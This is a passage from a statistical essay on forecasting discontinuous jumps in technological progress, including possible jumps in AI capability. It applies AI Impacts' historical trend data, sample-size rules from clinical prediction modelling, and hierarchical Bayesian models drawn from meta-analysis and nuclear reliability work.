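If large jumps were unrelated to the kind of measure, the chance of finding 11 or more of the 15 trends with large jumps among the 16 product features would be only 0.2%. This calculation assumes that the comparison was chosen in advance and that the trends are independent, so the evidence may be weaker than it looks.

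Grace drew up the categories while looking for patterns in data the team had already collected. The list of eight includes more jumps in the sizes of objects, in speeds across the Atlantic and, half-jokingly, in trends involving Isambard Kingdom Brunel. With that many comparisons among 38 trends, we should expect a few striking results by chance.

One of the patterns is also partly circular. Ten trends seemed linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had a jump of at least ten years. The 20 that kept a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. But a jump can change the apparent shape of a curve, so this difference would be hard to use in a forecast.

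Grace also warns that some kinds of trend may seem to jump more often only because their jumps are easier to notice. If two kinds jump equally often but outsiders are better at spotting jumps in one, the people who suggested cases to AI Impacts would have supplied mostly trends with jumps from that kind and a more mixed set from the other. Product features are relatively easy to measure, so researchers are more likely to study them and to find any jumps. Researchers are less likely to study measures of value, which take costs into account, because the data are so hard to collect. The study had only three value measures, none with a jump, and Grace thinks the researchers were more likely to miss jumps in them for the same reason.

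Overlap between trends weakens the comparison further. Judging by the case studies, the 11 product features with a large jump are four structure heights, two measures of ship size, three speeds for crossing the Atlantic, bridge spans and altitude. Merging the related measures leaves five separate cases. If the five product features without a large jump are all separate, the share drops from 11 of 16 to 5 of 10. The chance of such a lopsided result then rises from 0.2% to about 8%, and merging related trends in the other groups would probably raise it again.

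There may still be a real difference, since people presumably work harder on performance than on incidental features. But the table doesn't justify treating 69% and 0% as the rates for two established classes.

### How many predictors the data can support

A forecaster might want to use several characteristics at once, such as the kind of measure, the pace of progress and the amount of research. The standard tool for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the characteristics on the log-odds of a jump:

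$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

Medical researchers use the same method to predict disease, and they have studied how much data it needs. Their traditional rule of thumb is to have at least ten events, meaning patients who have the outcome, for each $\beta$ in the equation. AI Impacts' data have 15 trends with a large jump and 12 with a large robust one. Either number is enough for only one $\beta$, but distinguishing the four kinds of measure takes three.

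The rule is crude. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2019), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, found that one of their worked examples needed about five events per $\beta$ and another at least 23. They replaced the rule with several calculations, one of which limits overfitting, the tendency of a model to mistake accidents of its data for real effects:

$$n = \frac{P}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1-\dfrac{R^2}{S}\right)}$$

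Here $n$ is the number of cases needed and $P$ is the number of $\beta$ terms considered. $S$ is the factor by which we would have to multiply the estimated effects to make them right, on average, for new cases. Riley and colleagues aim for an $S$ of at least 0.9. $R^2$ measures how much the model explains, and its maximum is 0.74 for 15 events in 38 cases. If we cautiously assume that the model explains 15% of that maximum, we need 77 trends for one $\beta$ and 229 for the four kinds of measure. Even without predictors, we need 368 trends to estimate the overall share to within five percentage points. With 38 trends, the margin of error is about 16 points.

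The same approach can show how far to trust a model fitted to the existing data. An approximate formula for $S$ is:

$$S = 1 - \frac{P}{LR}$$

$LR$ measures how much better the model fits than a single rate for all trends. For the four kinds of measure it is 14.5, which gives an $S$ of 0.79. But Riley and colleagues count every $\beta$ a researcher considered, including those left out of the final model. Counting one $\beta$ for each of Grace's eight patterns lowers $S$ to 0.45, so on the log-odds scale the real differences between kinds would be less than half as large as they look. This calculation also treats the 38 trends as independent, which makes the model look better than it is.

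None of the six performance measures had a large jump, so the model fits best when their log-odds of a large jump are minus infinity. This problem is called separation. The fitting procedure keeps lowering the coefficient without reaching a best value, and the model gives any new performance measure no chance of a large jump. Multiplying the coefficient by 0.79 afterwards doesn't help, because it remains infinite.

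A penalised fit avoids infinite coefficients by penalising extreme ones. One common penalty has the same effect here as using the Jeffreys prior for each group, which gives the performance measures a 7% chance of a jump. Laplace's rule, which amounts to a stronger penalty, gives 13%. A penalty equivalent to adding ten trends that jump at the overall rate gives 25%. These estimates all look reasonable, but they depend largely on the strength of the penalty.

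Estimating that strength from the data works least well when the sample is small. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, point out that the estimate is often very imprecise, and that when a model fits unusually well by luck, it usually gets too little correction. More flexible methods make the problem worse, because machine learning can need over ten times as many events per predictor as ordinary regression.

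Rare characteristics add to the problem. *Adequate sample size for developing prediction models* (Ogundimu, Altman and Collins, 2016) used more than two million patient records to study predictors that few patients have, and concluded that the number of events per variable is not enough to determine how much data a model needs. A category such as "measures of AI", which has two trends, is similarly rare. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) argues that researchers should also allow for how much a model's performance would vary from one sample to another. With 38 overlapping trends, a forecaster can perhaps use one predictor, chosen in advance for reasons outside the data, and should shrink its estimated effect heavily.

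### Sorting the ten events by cause

A forecaster can ask what caused past jumps and whether the same cause is present in AI, instead of matching AI to trends with similar measures. The ten large robust jumps fall into three rough groups. Some happened when a technology crossed a threshold on a dimension other than the one measured, some came from a new physical phenomenon, and some came from one unusually large project.

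| Event | Likely cause | Could people have foreseen it? | Other plausible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Threshold in range | Yes, from the range and speed of aircraft | A prize that attracted competitors |
| R-7 missile | Threshold in range | Yes, from the speed of rockets | A large state project |
| Two telegraph cables | Threshold in cable length | Yes, though not the date | One promoter's persistence |
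| Nuclear weapons | New physical phenomenon | Only after the discovery of fission | Threshold, or outsized project |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | New physical phenomenon | Not before 1986 | Start of a faster trend |
| *Great Eastern* | Outsized project | Only by knowing Brunel's plans | An already accelerating trend |
| Paris Gun | Outsized project | Not from the altitude record | Unusual wartime demand |
| George Washington Bridge | Outsized project | Perhaps, from the new design theory | New engineering theory |
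| Pyramid of Djoser | Outsized project | No known warning | Start of a faster trend |

The threshold cases have the clearest logic. If a new technology with speed $s(t)$ gains enough range at time $t^*$, and the old technology's record $v(t)$ is rising at rate $v'(t)$, the jump in years is roughly:

$$\text{jump} \approx \frac{s(t^*) - v(t^*)}{v'(t^*)}$$

In 1919 the first non-stop transatlantic flight averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners, whose record had been rising by less than a quarter of a knot a year. Grace calculates that the missile would need a speed of about 7,000 knots to cover even the shortest distance across the Atlantic. Aircraft set a crossing record of 288 knots in 1945.

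Crossing a threshold produces a jump only if the new technology is already much faster than the old one. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, notes that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. Steam had passed the same kind of threshold as the aeroplane, but did not immediately improve the record. A forecaster therefore has to know both when the new technology will enter and how it will compare with the old one at that point.

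The two new physical phenomena came with less warning. Physicists had thought the leading theory of superconductivity ruled out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1983 two researchers gave up on the usual alloys and began testing oxides, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that superconducted at around that limit. YBa2Cu3O7 followed a year later. In 1985 there was little reason to expect the jump, though by late 1986 the new ceramic was at least a reason to expect surprises.

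Nuclear weapons could go in any of the three groups, because Grace lists a new form of energy, a project costing about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, late recognition that a bomb was possible, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. Korzekwa treats them as an exception to the usual pattern in which the first version of a technology is almost useless, because the Manhattan Project had to solve many practical problems before testing anything.

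The outsized projects are the most doubtful group. Korzekwa thinks many records for ships and structures happened mainly because someone had the means and desire to build something big with existing methods. This fits the *Great Eastern* and perhaps the pyramid. The George Washington Bridge belongs at least partly with new ideas, because it relied on an untested theory that a longer deck could be less stiff for its length. Its deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, compared with about 60 for most long suspension bridges of the time.

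Sorting the jumps explains them better than it predicts the next one, because it includes only cases where a jump happened. To calculate the chance that a new phenomenon causes a jump, we also need to count the new phenomena that caused none. Grace looked at a list of about 70 twentieth-century advances in basic science of similar standing, and two of them, or 3%, led to jumps in the table. The real figure could be considerably higher, because AI Impacts studied only 21 areas and many of the advances, such as discoveries about pulsars, gave nobody a new ability. Penicillin was also on the list, but it did not lead to a jump.

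Korzekwa found that less famous progress often came just before a famous invention, leaving the invention with a smaller jump or none. The laser arrived in 1960, after arc lamps and explosive argon flashes had raised the maximum intensity of artificial light. But that maximum took an average of about ten years to double before 1945, and six months in the 15 years after the laser. New phenomena may therefore predict faster growth better than they predict jumps, though Korzekwa offers these patterns as impressions and did not test them statistically.

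### Whether crowded fields jump less often

The most disputed characteristic is effort. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that many people will pursue an obviously valuable goal, and that in fields with a lot of spending, most progress is gradual on most measures. Many groups will have already tried the easy improvements, so no single group is likely to find a huge one. He sees no argument for expecting a jump in AI that is as strong as the physical reasons for expecting one from nuclear weapons. Shah takes a similar view.

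Shah applies the argument to printing. Before the press, by Shah's estimate, Europe produced about 50,000 manuscripts a year with roughly 25,000 person-years of labour, but far less labour went into finding better ways to copy books. The relevant quantity for this argument is the effort spent on raising the measure itself, which can be small even in a large industry.

The table by kind of measure fits this view, since large jumps occurred in 14 of 24 product and technical features but in none of the six performance measures. But nobody has measured the effort behind each trend, and Grace lists the relationship as an open question.

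Critics object that supporters of the theory can choose the boundary of a "field" after seeing the result. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight in 1903, but many more were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. If a small group built human-level AI with an unexpected technique, a supporter could call that technique an uncrowded field. If a large company built it gradually, the same supporter could point to the crowded field of AI. The theory would fit either outcome, so it couldn't help us predict which one will happen.

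Superconductors show how much it matters where one draws the boundary around similar trends. Scientists had been looking for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures since 1911, which suggests a mature field, but very few had looked among oxides. The 140-year jump came in 1987, after a surprising result in 1986 had drawn other researchers to the new materials. One could count it as a jump in an old field, a neglected niche or a niche that had just become crowded.

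Supporters partly answer this by pointing out that jumps in small areas average out if we draw the boundary more widely. If one of 100 equally important subfields makes a century of progress at once, the average across all of them advances by only a year. Christiano's prediction is about large tasks that people care about, and he concedes that a neglected technique can transform a small area. He also expects a new technique to start out worse than the old one and to attract investment before overtaking it, so observers would see two continuous curves approaching each other.

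But subfields are rarely equally important. Nuclear weapons might have been a modest advance when averaged over all branches of military technology, but they changed warfare completely. Critics add that turning an idea into a working product takes less work in software than in hardware, which would leave others less time to notice and invest. Christiano accepts that AI could look fairly different within 20 years, though probably not within five, so the two sides disagree more about how suddenly new ideas raise performance than about the ideas themselves.

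Effort can also rise abruptly. The Manhattan Project presumably spent far more than earlier research on explosives, and that increase explains much of the resulting jump. Fields with high but steady spending best support Christiano's argument. If AI systems take over much of AI research, effective effort could change quickly, and a record of slow progress in crowded human fields would be a weaker guide to AI progress.

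A fair test would set the boundary first, for example by recording annual research spending on each measure ten years before any jump. Without such a test, research effort is a good reason to lower the estimate for AI somewhat, but how much to lower it is a judgement.

### Shah's adjustments

Shah adjusted for where on the curve a jump would have to fall, then gave three more reasons for an estimate below 5%. People have worked hard on AI for about 60 years, nobody can point to something that should cause a jump, and the jump in dispute is much larger than the ones on Sempere's list.

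The lack of a visible cause is good evidence against a jump only if earlier jumps had visible causes. Of the ten events, the flight, the missile and the two cables gave several years' warning, and nuclear weapons might count as a fifth. So 50% to 60% of the jumps would have had no visible cause some years ahead. Bayes' rule also requires the share of trends that never jumped and had no apparent cause for a jump. If that share is 100%, the lack of a cause multiplies the odds of a jump by 0.5 to 0.6. If it is 80%, the upper figure rises to 0.75. A starting probability of 5% therefore falls to between 2.6% and 3.8%. Shah suspected that hindsight might make the causes of nuclear weapons and spaceflight look clearer than they were at the time, which would make the reduction smaller.

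Adjusting for size is harder. Four of the ten events were jumps of more than 1,000 years, so counting only jumps that large would cut the probability by about 60%. But a jump's size in years is a poor guide to its consequences, as the records for tall structures show. Shah raised a related objection to the adjustment, that an ordinary jump in AI's abilities could have much larger effects because AI matters more than most technologies.

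Multiplying the three adjustments together assumes that they are independent, but they probably overlap. A crowded field has more people watching for the cause of a jump, so effort and the lack of a visible cause are partly the same evidence. For example, multiplying 5% by 0.5 for effort, 0.6 for the lack of a visible cause and 0.4 for size gives 0.6%. If each adjustment could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the answer could be anywhere from less than 0.1% to nearly 5%.

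Shah said the very low result ignored the possibility that the reasoning was wrong. If there is a 20% chance that all three adjustments are mistaken and 5% is right, the probability rises from 0.6% to 1.5%. When an estimate is this low, the chance that the argument is wrong can contribute more to the final probability than the argument itself.

### Predicting rates of progress from patents

Forecasters have had more success predicting how fast technologies improve. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) estimates annual improvement rates for 1,757 technologies, which cover 97% of US patents granted between 1976 and mid-2015. It defines a technology as a set of at least 100 patents that share both a US patent class and an international one.

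Their predictor is centrality, which measures how often a patent lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents. Singh and colleagues compared each patent's centrality with its value in randomly rearranged citation networks, to make patents from different years and fields comparable. They then averaged the results for each technology and fitted this equation to 30 technologies with known rates:

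$$K = e^{\,6.217X - 4.974} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

$X$ is the average centrality (from 0 to 1), $K$ is the annual rate of improvement, and the last term corrects for converting from a logarithmic scale. Before that correction, an $X$ of 0.3 gives about 4% a year and an $X$ of 0.7 gives about 54%. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 229% for software that manages networks.

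Thirty cases can be enough to fit this equation because it uses a single strong predictor and every technology has a measured rate, often from decades of data. In earlier work by Triulzi and colleagues, a closely related measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the rate, explaining about 64% of its variation. For a continuous outcome with a similarly strong signal, Riley and colleagues recommend only about seven cases per predictor to limit overfitting, but at least 235 in total to measure the scatter around the predictions accurately. Individual estimates therefore need wider margins than the correlation might suggest.

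Nobody has shown that centrality predicts jumps. In the model, each technology improves at a roughly constant exponential rate, and a jump is a departure from that rate. The data don't allow much of a test either, because nine of the ten large robust jumps happened before 1976, when the patent records begin. Singh and colleagues also note that researchers have rarely measured long-run performance in software, the area closest to AI.

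The predicted rates can still help a forecaster judge how large an improvement a jump would require. At a rate $k$, ten years of progress multiplies performance by $e^{10k}$, which is a gain of 21% for the slowest technology in the study and nearly nine-billion-fold for the fastest. One good product might be enough for a moderate jump in hair removal, but it is hard to imagine a single release of network software improving performance enough for one.

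## Combining the trends in a hierarchical model

For performance measures, a hierarchical model gives a forecast between the zero from no pooling and the 39% from complete pooling. It assumes that each kind of trend has its own rate of jumps and that these rates come from a common distribution, which the forecaster also estimates. With this partial pooling, the estimate for each kind also draws on data from the others, and does so most when that kind has few trends or when the kinds appear to have similar rates.

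AI Impacts published raw counts and ratios for each kind but no hierarchical fit, so the fit below is only an illustration. It uses the counts of all large jumps, whether or not they were robust. These counts overlap and their categories were defined after the fact, and both problems also affect the fit.

### The model for counts

Suppose there are $n_j$ trends of kind $j$, of which $y_j$ had a large jump, and let $\theta_j$ be the underlying share of such trends that jump. The model has three levels:

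$$
\begin{aligned}
y_j \mid \theta_j &\sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\ \theta_j)\\
\theta_j \mid m, s &\sim \text{Beta}(ms,\ (1-m)s)\\
(m, s) &\sim p(m, s)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $m$ is the average share across kinds, and $s$ controls how tightly the kinds cluster around it. The standard deviation of the shares is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(s+1)}$. If $m$ is 39%, that comes to 35 percentage points when $s$ is 1, 22 points when $s$ is 4 and 11 points when $s$ is 20. The distribution $p(m,s)$ is called a hyperprior, because it is a prior for the parameters of another prior.

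For fixed $m$ and $s$, the updating rule for Beta priors gives $\theta_j$ a Beta posterior with parameters $y_j+ms$ and $n_j-y_j+(1-m)s$. The mean of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so:

$$E[\theta_j \mid y_j] = \frac{y_j+ms}{n_j+s} = \frac{n_j}{n_j+s}\cdot\frac{y_j}{n_j} + \frac{s}{n_j+s}\cdot m$$

The prior therefore works like $s$ extra trends of the same kind that jumped at the average rate. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the kind's own share and $m$. The pull towards $m$, called shrinkage, is strongest for kinds with few trends. The estimates below set $m$ to 15/38, the overall share.

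| Kind of measure | Trends with a large jump | Raw share | $s=1$ | $s=4$ | $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 11 of 16 | 69% | 67% | 63% | 52% |
| Technical features | 3 of 8 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 39% |
| Product performance | 0 of 6 | 0% | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| All others | 1 of 8 | 13% | 15% | 21% | 32% |

The estimate for performance measures, the kind closest to an index of AI ability, rises from 6% to 30% as $s$ goes from 1 to 20. When $s$ is 4, the average across kinds has 40% of the weight in the estimate for the six performance measures and 20% in the estimate for the sixteen product features. As $s$ approaches zero, the estimates approach the raw shares, and as $s$ grows without limit, they all approach 39%.

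Shrinkage usually improves a set of estimates taken together, but it can make the estimate for an unusual kind worse. If the true share for performance measures were 2%, the raw estimate of zero would be closer to it than any of the shrunken estimates. The forecaster has to decide how plausible such an unusual kind is, which in this model depends on $s$.

### Estimating $s$ from four kinds

We can compare values of $s$ by how probable they make the four counts. Averaging over the unknown $\theta_j$ gives the beta-binomial distribution, where $B$ is the beta function:

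$$P(y_1,\dots,y_4 \mid m,s) = \prod_{j=1}^{4}\binom{n_j}{y_j}\frac{B\big(y_j+ms,\ n_j-y_j+(1-m)s\big)}{B\big(ms,\ (1-m)s\big)}$$

With $m$ fixed at 39%, the best-fitting value of $s$ is about 3. The table shows how well other values fit, as a share of the best fit. Its last column repeats the calculation after merging the related product features, which changes 11 of 16 to 5 of 10 and lowers $m$ to 28%.

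| Value of $s$ | Fit to the original counts | Fit after merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 23% |
| 4 | 96% | 84% |
| 20 | 34% | 96% |
| Infinite (one rate for all kinds) | 8% | 76% |

On the original counts, $s=1$ and $s=20$ both fit tolerably well, although they imply very different forecasts for performance measures. The best value of $s$ fits about twelve times as well as a single rate for every kind, which looks like decent evidence that the kinds differ, but most of that evidence disappears after merging. The best value then moves to about 12 and fits only 1.3 times as well as a single rate.

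A common shortcut, called empirical Bayes, is to use only the best-fitting value of $s$. Here that value is 3, which gives 13% for performance measures. But values of $s$ several times larger or smaller fit almost as well, and reporting only the 13% hides this. A full hierarchical analysis averages over all values of $s$, weighting each by its fit and by the hyperprior. With only four groups, the hyperprior has a large effect on the answer.

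| Prior on $s$, with $m$ fixed at 39% | Estimate for performance measures |
|---|---|
| All correlations between trends of the same kind equally likely | 12% |
| Half-Cauchy with scale 1 on the spread of the log-odds | 17% |
| All values of $s$ from 0 to 20 equally likely | 21% |
| All values of $s$ from 0 to 1,000 equally likely | 36% |

The first row uses the correlation from the design effect, $\rho$, which equals $1/(s+1)$ in this model. The half-Cauchy distribution in the second row is highest at zero and falls slowly, so it favours modest differences between kinds without excluding big ones. The highest estimate is three times the lowest, even though a forecaster might call any of these four priors uninformative.

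The flat prior from 0 to 1,000 is the worst choice. It puts 98% of its weight on values of $s$ above 20, where the kinds are nearly identical. The data do too little to correct this, because the fit levels off at 8% of its best value as $s$ grows, instead of falling to zero. Raising the limit would therefore push the estimate closer to 39%.

Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, describes the same problem in the standard model for continuous outcomes, where the spread between groups is a standard deviation $\sigma$. Data from a few groups can't rule out a spread of zero, so a prior concentrated near zero determines the estimate, even if the prior looks vague. Statistical software had popularized one such prior, the inverse-gamma distribution with both parameters set to a tiny number such as 0.001. Gelman found that the results depended on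 which number the analyst chose.

Gelman's example is a set of test-coaching programmes in eight American schools. With all eight schools, a uniform prior on $\sigma$ worked well, and most of the posterior lay below 20 points on a test scored from 200 to 800. With only the first three, the same prior gave a posterior with a long tail of impossibly large values, which would have caused too little shrinkage. Gelman replaced it with a half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25 points, a little higher than the expected spread, and this removed most of the tail.

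The resulting advice is to start with a uniform prior on $\sigma$ when there are at least about five groups, and to use a weakly informative one when there are fewer. AI Impacts' four kinds are just below that threshold. In the second row of the table, the scale of 1 means that a typical kind's odds of a jump might be above or below the average by a factor of nearly three. That seems reasonable for technologies, but it is a guess. *3 new priors you can't do without*, a post on Gelman's blog, similarly says that almost any prior works with enough groups, but that real problems rarely have enough.

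### Lessons from meta-analyses of few studies

Medical researchers face this problem when they combine a handful of trials. In a random-effects meta-analysis, each trial has its own true effect, and these effects vary around an average $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$. Each trial corresponds to one kind of trend. Like $s$, $\tau$ controls how much the estimates are pooled, but a large $\tau$ means little pooling.

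*Utilizing subgroup information in random-effects meta-analysis of few studies* (2025) cites a comparison by Bender and colleagues, who concluded that no available frequentist method was satisfactory in every case when there were very few studies. The paper proposes combining results for subgroups of patients instead of whole trials, which gives the analyst more units.

A forecaster could try something similar by grouping the trends into AI Impacts' 21 areas instead of four kinds. The guess of 0.7 for the correlation within an area corresponds to an $s$ of about 0.4. If the two AI trends count as one area, and 32% of all trends have a large robust jump, the estimate for another AI trend is then:

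$$\frac{0 + 0.32 \times 0.43}{2 + 0.43} \approx 6\%$$

The 6% estimate is much lower than the 17% from the Jeffreys prior because trends in the same area often share an outcome. But much of that similarity comes from single events that moved several records at once, such as the building of the Pyramid of Djoser. A new measure of AI would share its outcome with chess ratings only if a similar event affected both, so 6% is probably too low.

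Another remedy is to estimate the spread from a larger collection of comparable problems. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) studies how consistently particular DNA variants affect particular regulatory proteins. When a variant-protein pair has only a few studies, the estimate of $\tau$ is often zero, which amounts to assuming that all the studies have the same true effect. The paper prevents this with a prior for $\tau$ based on many other pairs.

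No comparable collection of technology data sets exists. In Sempere's list, big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow fields (24%), which is a small hint that $s$ is large for that way of dividing technologies. Dividing technologies in several more ways, chosen before looking at the outcomes, would give better evidence about $s$ than a more sophisticated analysis of the same four counts.

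*Fluoride Varnish in a Changing Preventive Environment* (2025), a reanalysis of dental trials, shows how to choose a prior when no such collection is available. It treats the prior on $\tau$ as more important than the prior on the average, and bases it on the range of true effects each value of $\tau$ would imply. A technology forecaster can do the same with $s$. If $s$ is 1, some kinds of trend almost never jump and others almost always do. A forecaster who doubts this should give low values of $s$ less weight.

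### A kind of trend not yet seen

AI may not belong to any of the four kinds. An index that combines dozens of benchmarks is not obviously like the productivity of a cotton gin, and nobody has counted jumps in such indices. A new kind has no data of its own, so $n_j$ and $y_j$ are both zero and the estimate is $m$, whatever the value of $s$. But $s$ still determines how far the true share for that kind might be from $m$.

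| | $s=1$ | $s=4$ | $s=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the next trend jumps | 39% | 39% | 39% |
| Middle 95% of possible shares for the new kind | 0% to 99% | 5% to 84% | 20% to 61% |
| Chance that the share is above 20% | 59% | 78% | 97% |
| Forecast for a second trend if the first jumps | 70% | 52% | 42% |
| Forecast for a second trend if the first doesn't | 20% | 32% | 38% |

The spread doesn't affect the forecast for a single trend, but it matters when the forecaster considers several measures of the same new kind or wants to learn from early results. For example, the chance that none of six such trends jumps is 33% when $s$ is 1 and 7% when $s$ is 20.

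These ranges treat $m$ as known, but it is uncertain too. When $s$ is 4, the correlation within a kind is 0.2, and the design effect makes the 38 trends equivalent to about 14 independent ones. The standard error of $m$ is then about 13 percentage points. The sixteen product features resemble one another, so they should count as fewer than sixteen independent trends. Weighting each kind by its effective number of trends lowers $m$ from 39% to about 32%, and the estimate for performance measures from 16% to 13%.

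Meta-analysts make the same distinction between a confidence interval for the average effect and a prediction interval for the effect in a new trial, which is wider because it includes the variation between trials. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) builds a prediction interval by simulation. Each round draws a plausible $\tau$, then a plausible average given that $\tau$, and finally an effect for the new trial. Over many rounds, the results reflect all three sources of uncertainty. According to the paper, Bayesian prediction intervals can depend on the prior and may perform poorly when there are few trials. A forecaster who gives an interval for a new kind of trend should therefore also state the hyperprior.

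The fluoride study reports the probability that a new comparable trial would show any benefit and the probability that it would show at least a 20% reduction, which are more useful than an interval. The row above for shares over 20% follows that example. An organisation with a 20% threshold can read that row as the chance that the true rate for the new kind is high enough to justify preparing. But if the decision concerns only one trend, the 39% is the figure to compare with the threshold.

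### The version for rates per year

A share of trends takes no account of how long anyone watched them. For annual rates, the corresponding model uses a Poisson distribution for the number of jumps and a Gamma distribution for the rates. If trend $j$ had $k_j$ jumps in $T_j$ years:

$$k_j \mid \lambda_j \sim \text{Poisson}(\lambda_j T_j), \qquad \lambda_j \sim \text{Gamma}(\alpha,\ \beta), \qquad E[\lambda_j \mid k_j] = \frac{k_j+\alpha}{T_j+\beta}$$

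The prior has a mean of $\alpha/\beta$ and has the same effect as adding $\alpha$ jumps and $\beta$ years to each trend's record. A trend's own jump rate and the prior mean get equal weight when the record is $\beta$ years long, so estimates from shorter records shrink more toward the prior mean.

Kelly and Atwood (2008), in *Bayesian Modeling of Population Variability*, fit this model to 23 records of how often nuclear plants lost their outside power supply. The records range from 4 to 26 years and contain 29 losses in total. The best fit has an $\alpha$ of 2.1 and a $\beta$ of 23 years, for an average of 0.09 losses a year. One record has one loss in 3.9 years, and another has five in 21.5 years. Their raw rates are similar, at 0.25 and 0.23 a year, but the model lowers the first to 0.12 and the second only to 0.16 because the second record is much longer.

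Suppose the average rate of large robust jumps is 0.1% a year. The table gives the estimates for three trends under a weak, a moderate and a strong prior, each with that average.

| Trend | Jumps and length of record | $\beta=100$ years | $\beta=1{,}000$ years | $\beta=10{,}000$ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess ratings | None in 34 years | 0.07% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Temperature of superconduction | One in about 80 years | 0.61% | 0.19% | 0.11% |
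| Tallest structure ever | One in about 11,000 years | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.05% |

The strength of the prior again hardly affects the estimate for chess. It changes the estimate for superconductors more than fivefold, because one jump in 80 years could mean that this trend is prone to jumps or could have happened by chance.

For an entirely new trend, the chance of at least one jump in the next $t$ years is:

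$$1 - \left(1+\frac{t}{\beta}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

Over ten years, this probability is between 0.95% and 1% under all three priors. Over a century, it ranges from 6.7% to 9.5%. A short-term forecast for a new trend therefore depends almost entirely on the average rate, so how AI Impacts chose its trends matters more than $\beta$. The model also assumes that each trend's rate stays constant, which is doubtful for the longest records.

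### How nuclear engineers set a prior for one plant

The closest established practice comes from nuclear safety, where analysts need failure rates for pumps and valves that may never have failed at the plant they are studying. Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, proposed using Bayes' theorem twice. The first stage estimates a general distribution of failure rates from the records of many plants. The second uses that distribution as the prior for a particular plant and updates it on the plant's own record.

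Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2005) describe two-stage models as standard practice and give the German and Swedish reliability databases as examples. Kelly and Atwood say that analysts working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have widely used empirical Bayes instead. *Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment* treats Kaplan's procedure as an approach from a time when computers and software limited what analysts could do. Kaplan replaced difficult integrals with sums over a grid of values, whereas modern programs simulate the full model directly.

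The engineers' task is easier than a technology forecaster's, partly because they define a failure in advance and record operating time whether or not anything fails. AI Impacts, by contrast, looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A new plant with familiar equipment also clearly belongs with the old ones, but people dispute whether AI belongs to the historical population, so a forecaster may need a mixture model that lets AI fall outside it.

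Data also correct a bad prior much sooner in the power-loss example, where a plant's own record has half the weight after 23 years. For a jump rate with a $\beta$ of 1,000 years, the observed record would have half the weight only after 1,000 years.

Even in this favourable setting, the hyperprior can matter a great deal. Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, explain that observing the plants for longer does not solve this problem. Analysts eventually learn each plant's failure rate almost exactly, but they still have the same number of plants from which to estimate how rates vary. With about ten plants, the data never overwhelm the hyperprior. The same would be true of AI Impacts' four kinds of trend, even if someone found hundreds more trends of each kind.

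Bunea and colleagues show that the Gamma model has another weakness, which is that its fit has no single peak as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary, only a long ridge along which both keep growing. Analysts therefore have to cut the ridge off somewhere, and different reasonable cut-offs changed the median and the upper limit of the estimated failure rate by up to a factor of five. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both very large and their ratio is fixed, all plants share one rate, so the ridge causes the same problem as the flat prior on $s$ up to 1,000.

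The shape of the distribution across groups can also matter. For three plants with one failure between them, Bunea and colleagues found a median failure rate of roughly 0.0002 an hour with a Gamma distribution and less than half that with a lognormal, which has a heavier upper tail. Kelly and Atwood give a more extreme case, in which failure rates for digital control equipment vary over several orders of magnitude. The predicted average rate for a new source was 0.09 with a Gamma distribution and 1.1 with a lognormal and a wide hyperprior, although the medians were close, at 0.011 and 0.007.

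Kelly and Atwood conclude that the median may represent such data better than the mean. A forecaster, however, usually wants the probability of an event in a given period, not the median or mean rate. That probability can't exceed one, however high the rate, so extreme rates have a limited effect on it. Calculated from the published summaries, the chance of at least one failure in one unit of operating time is roughly 7% under both distributions, even though their means differ by a factor of twelve. When jump rates are expected to vary widely between trends, it is therefore better to average the probabilities of a jump than the rates.

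### Checks on a fit

Anyone who fits a hierarchical model to the historical jumps should repeat the fit with several hyperpriors and publish all the results. Gelman regards any uninformative prior as provisional. If the posterior looks absurd, the analyst knows something that the prior left out and should revise the prior. For performance measures, the flat prior up to 1,000 fails this test because hardly anyone believes that all kinds of trend are as similar as it implies. The other three priors give estimates from 12% to 21%, and I would report that range rather than a single figure.

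The analyst should also check that the simulation has converged. Kelly and Atwood first fitted the power-loss data with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as the parameters. The two were almost perfectly correlated, so the simulation had not converged after more than a million steps. When they switched to the mean and the relative spread, it converged within a few thousand. Using $m$ and $s$ for the model of counts has a similar advantage.

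A harder test leaves out one kind of trend at a time and predicts it from the rest. Without the product features, 4 of the remaining 22 trends had a large jump, or 18%. If all kinds shared that rate, the chance of at least 11 jumps in 16 new trends, the count for product features, would be about 1 in 80,000. The chance rises to 0.1% when $s$ is 20, 3% when $s$ is 4 and 11% when $s$ is 1. A forecaster who had relied on heavy pooling before anyone studied product features would have been badly wrong. However, if the correct count for product features is 5 of 10, the chance of at least that many jumps is 2% even with a single rate, so heavy pooling is harder to dismiss.

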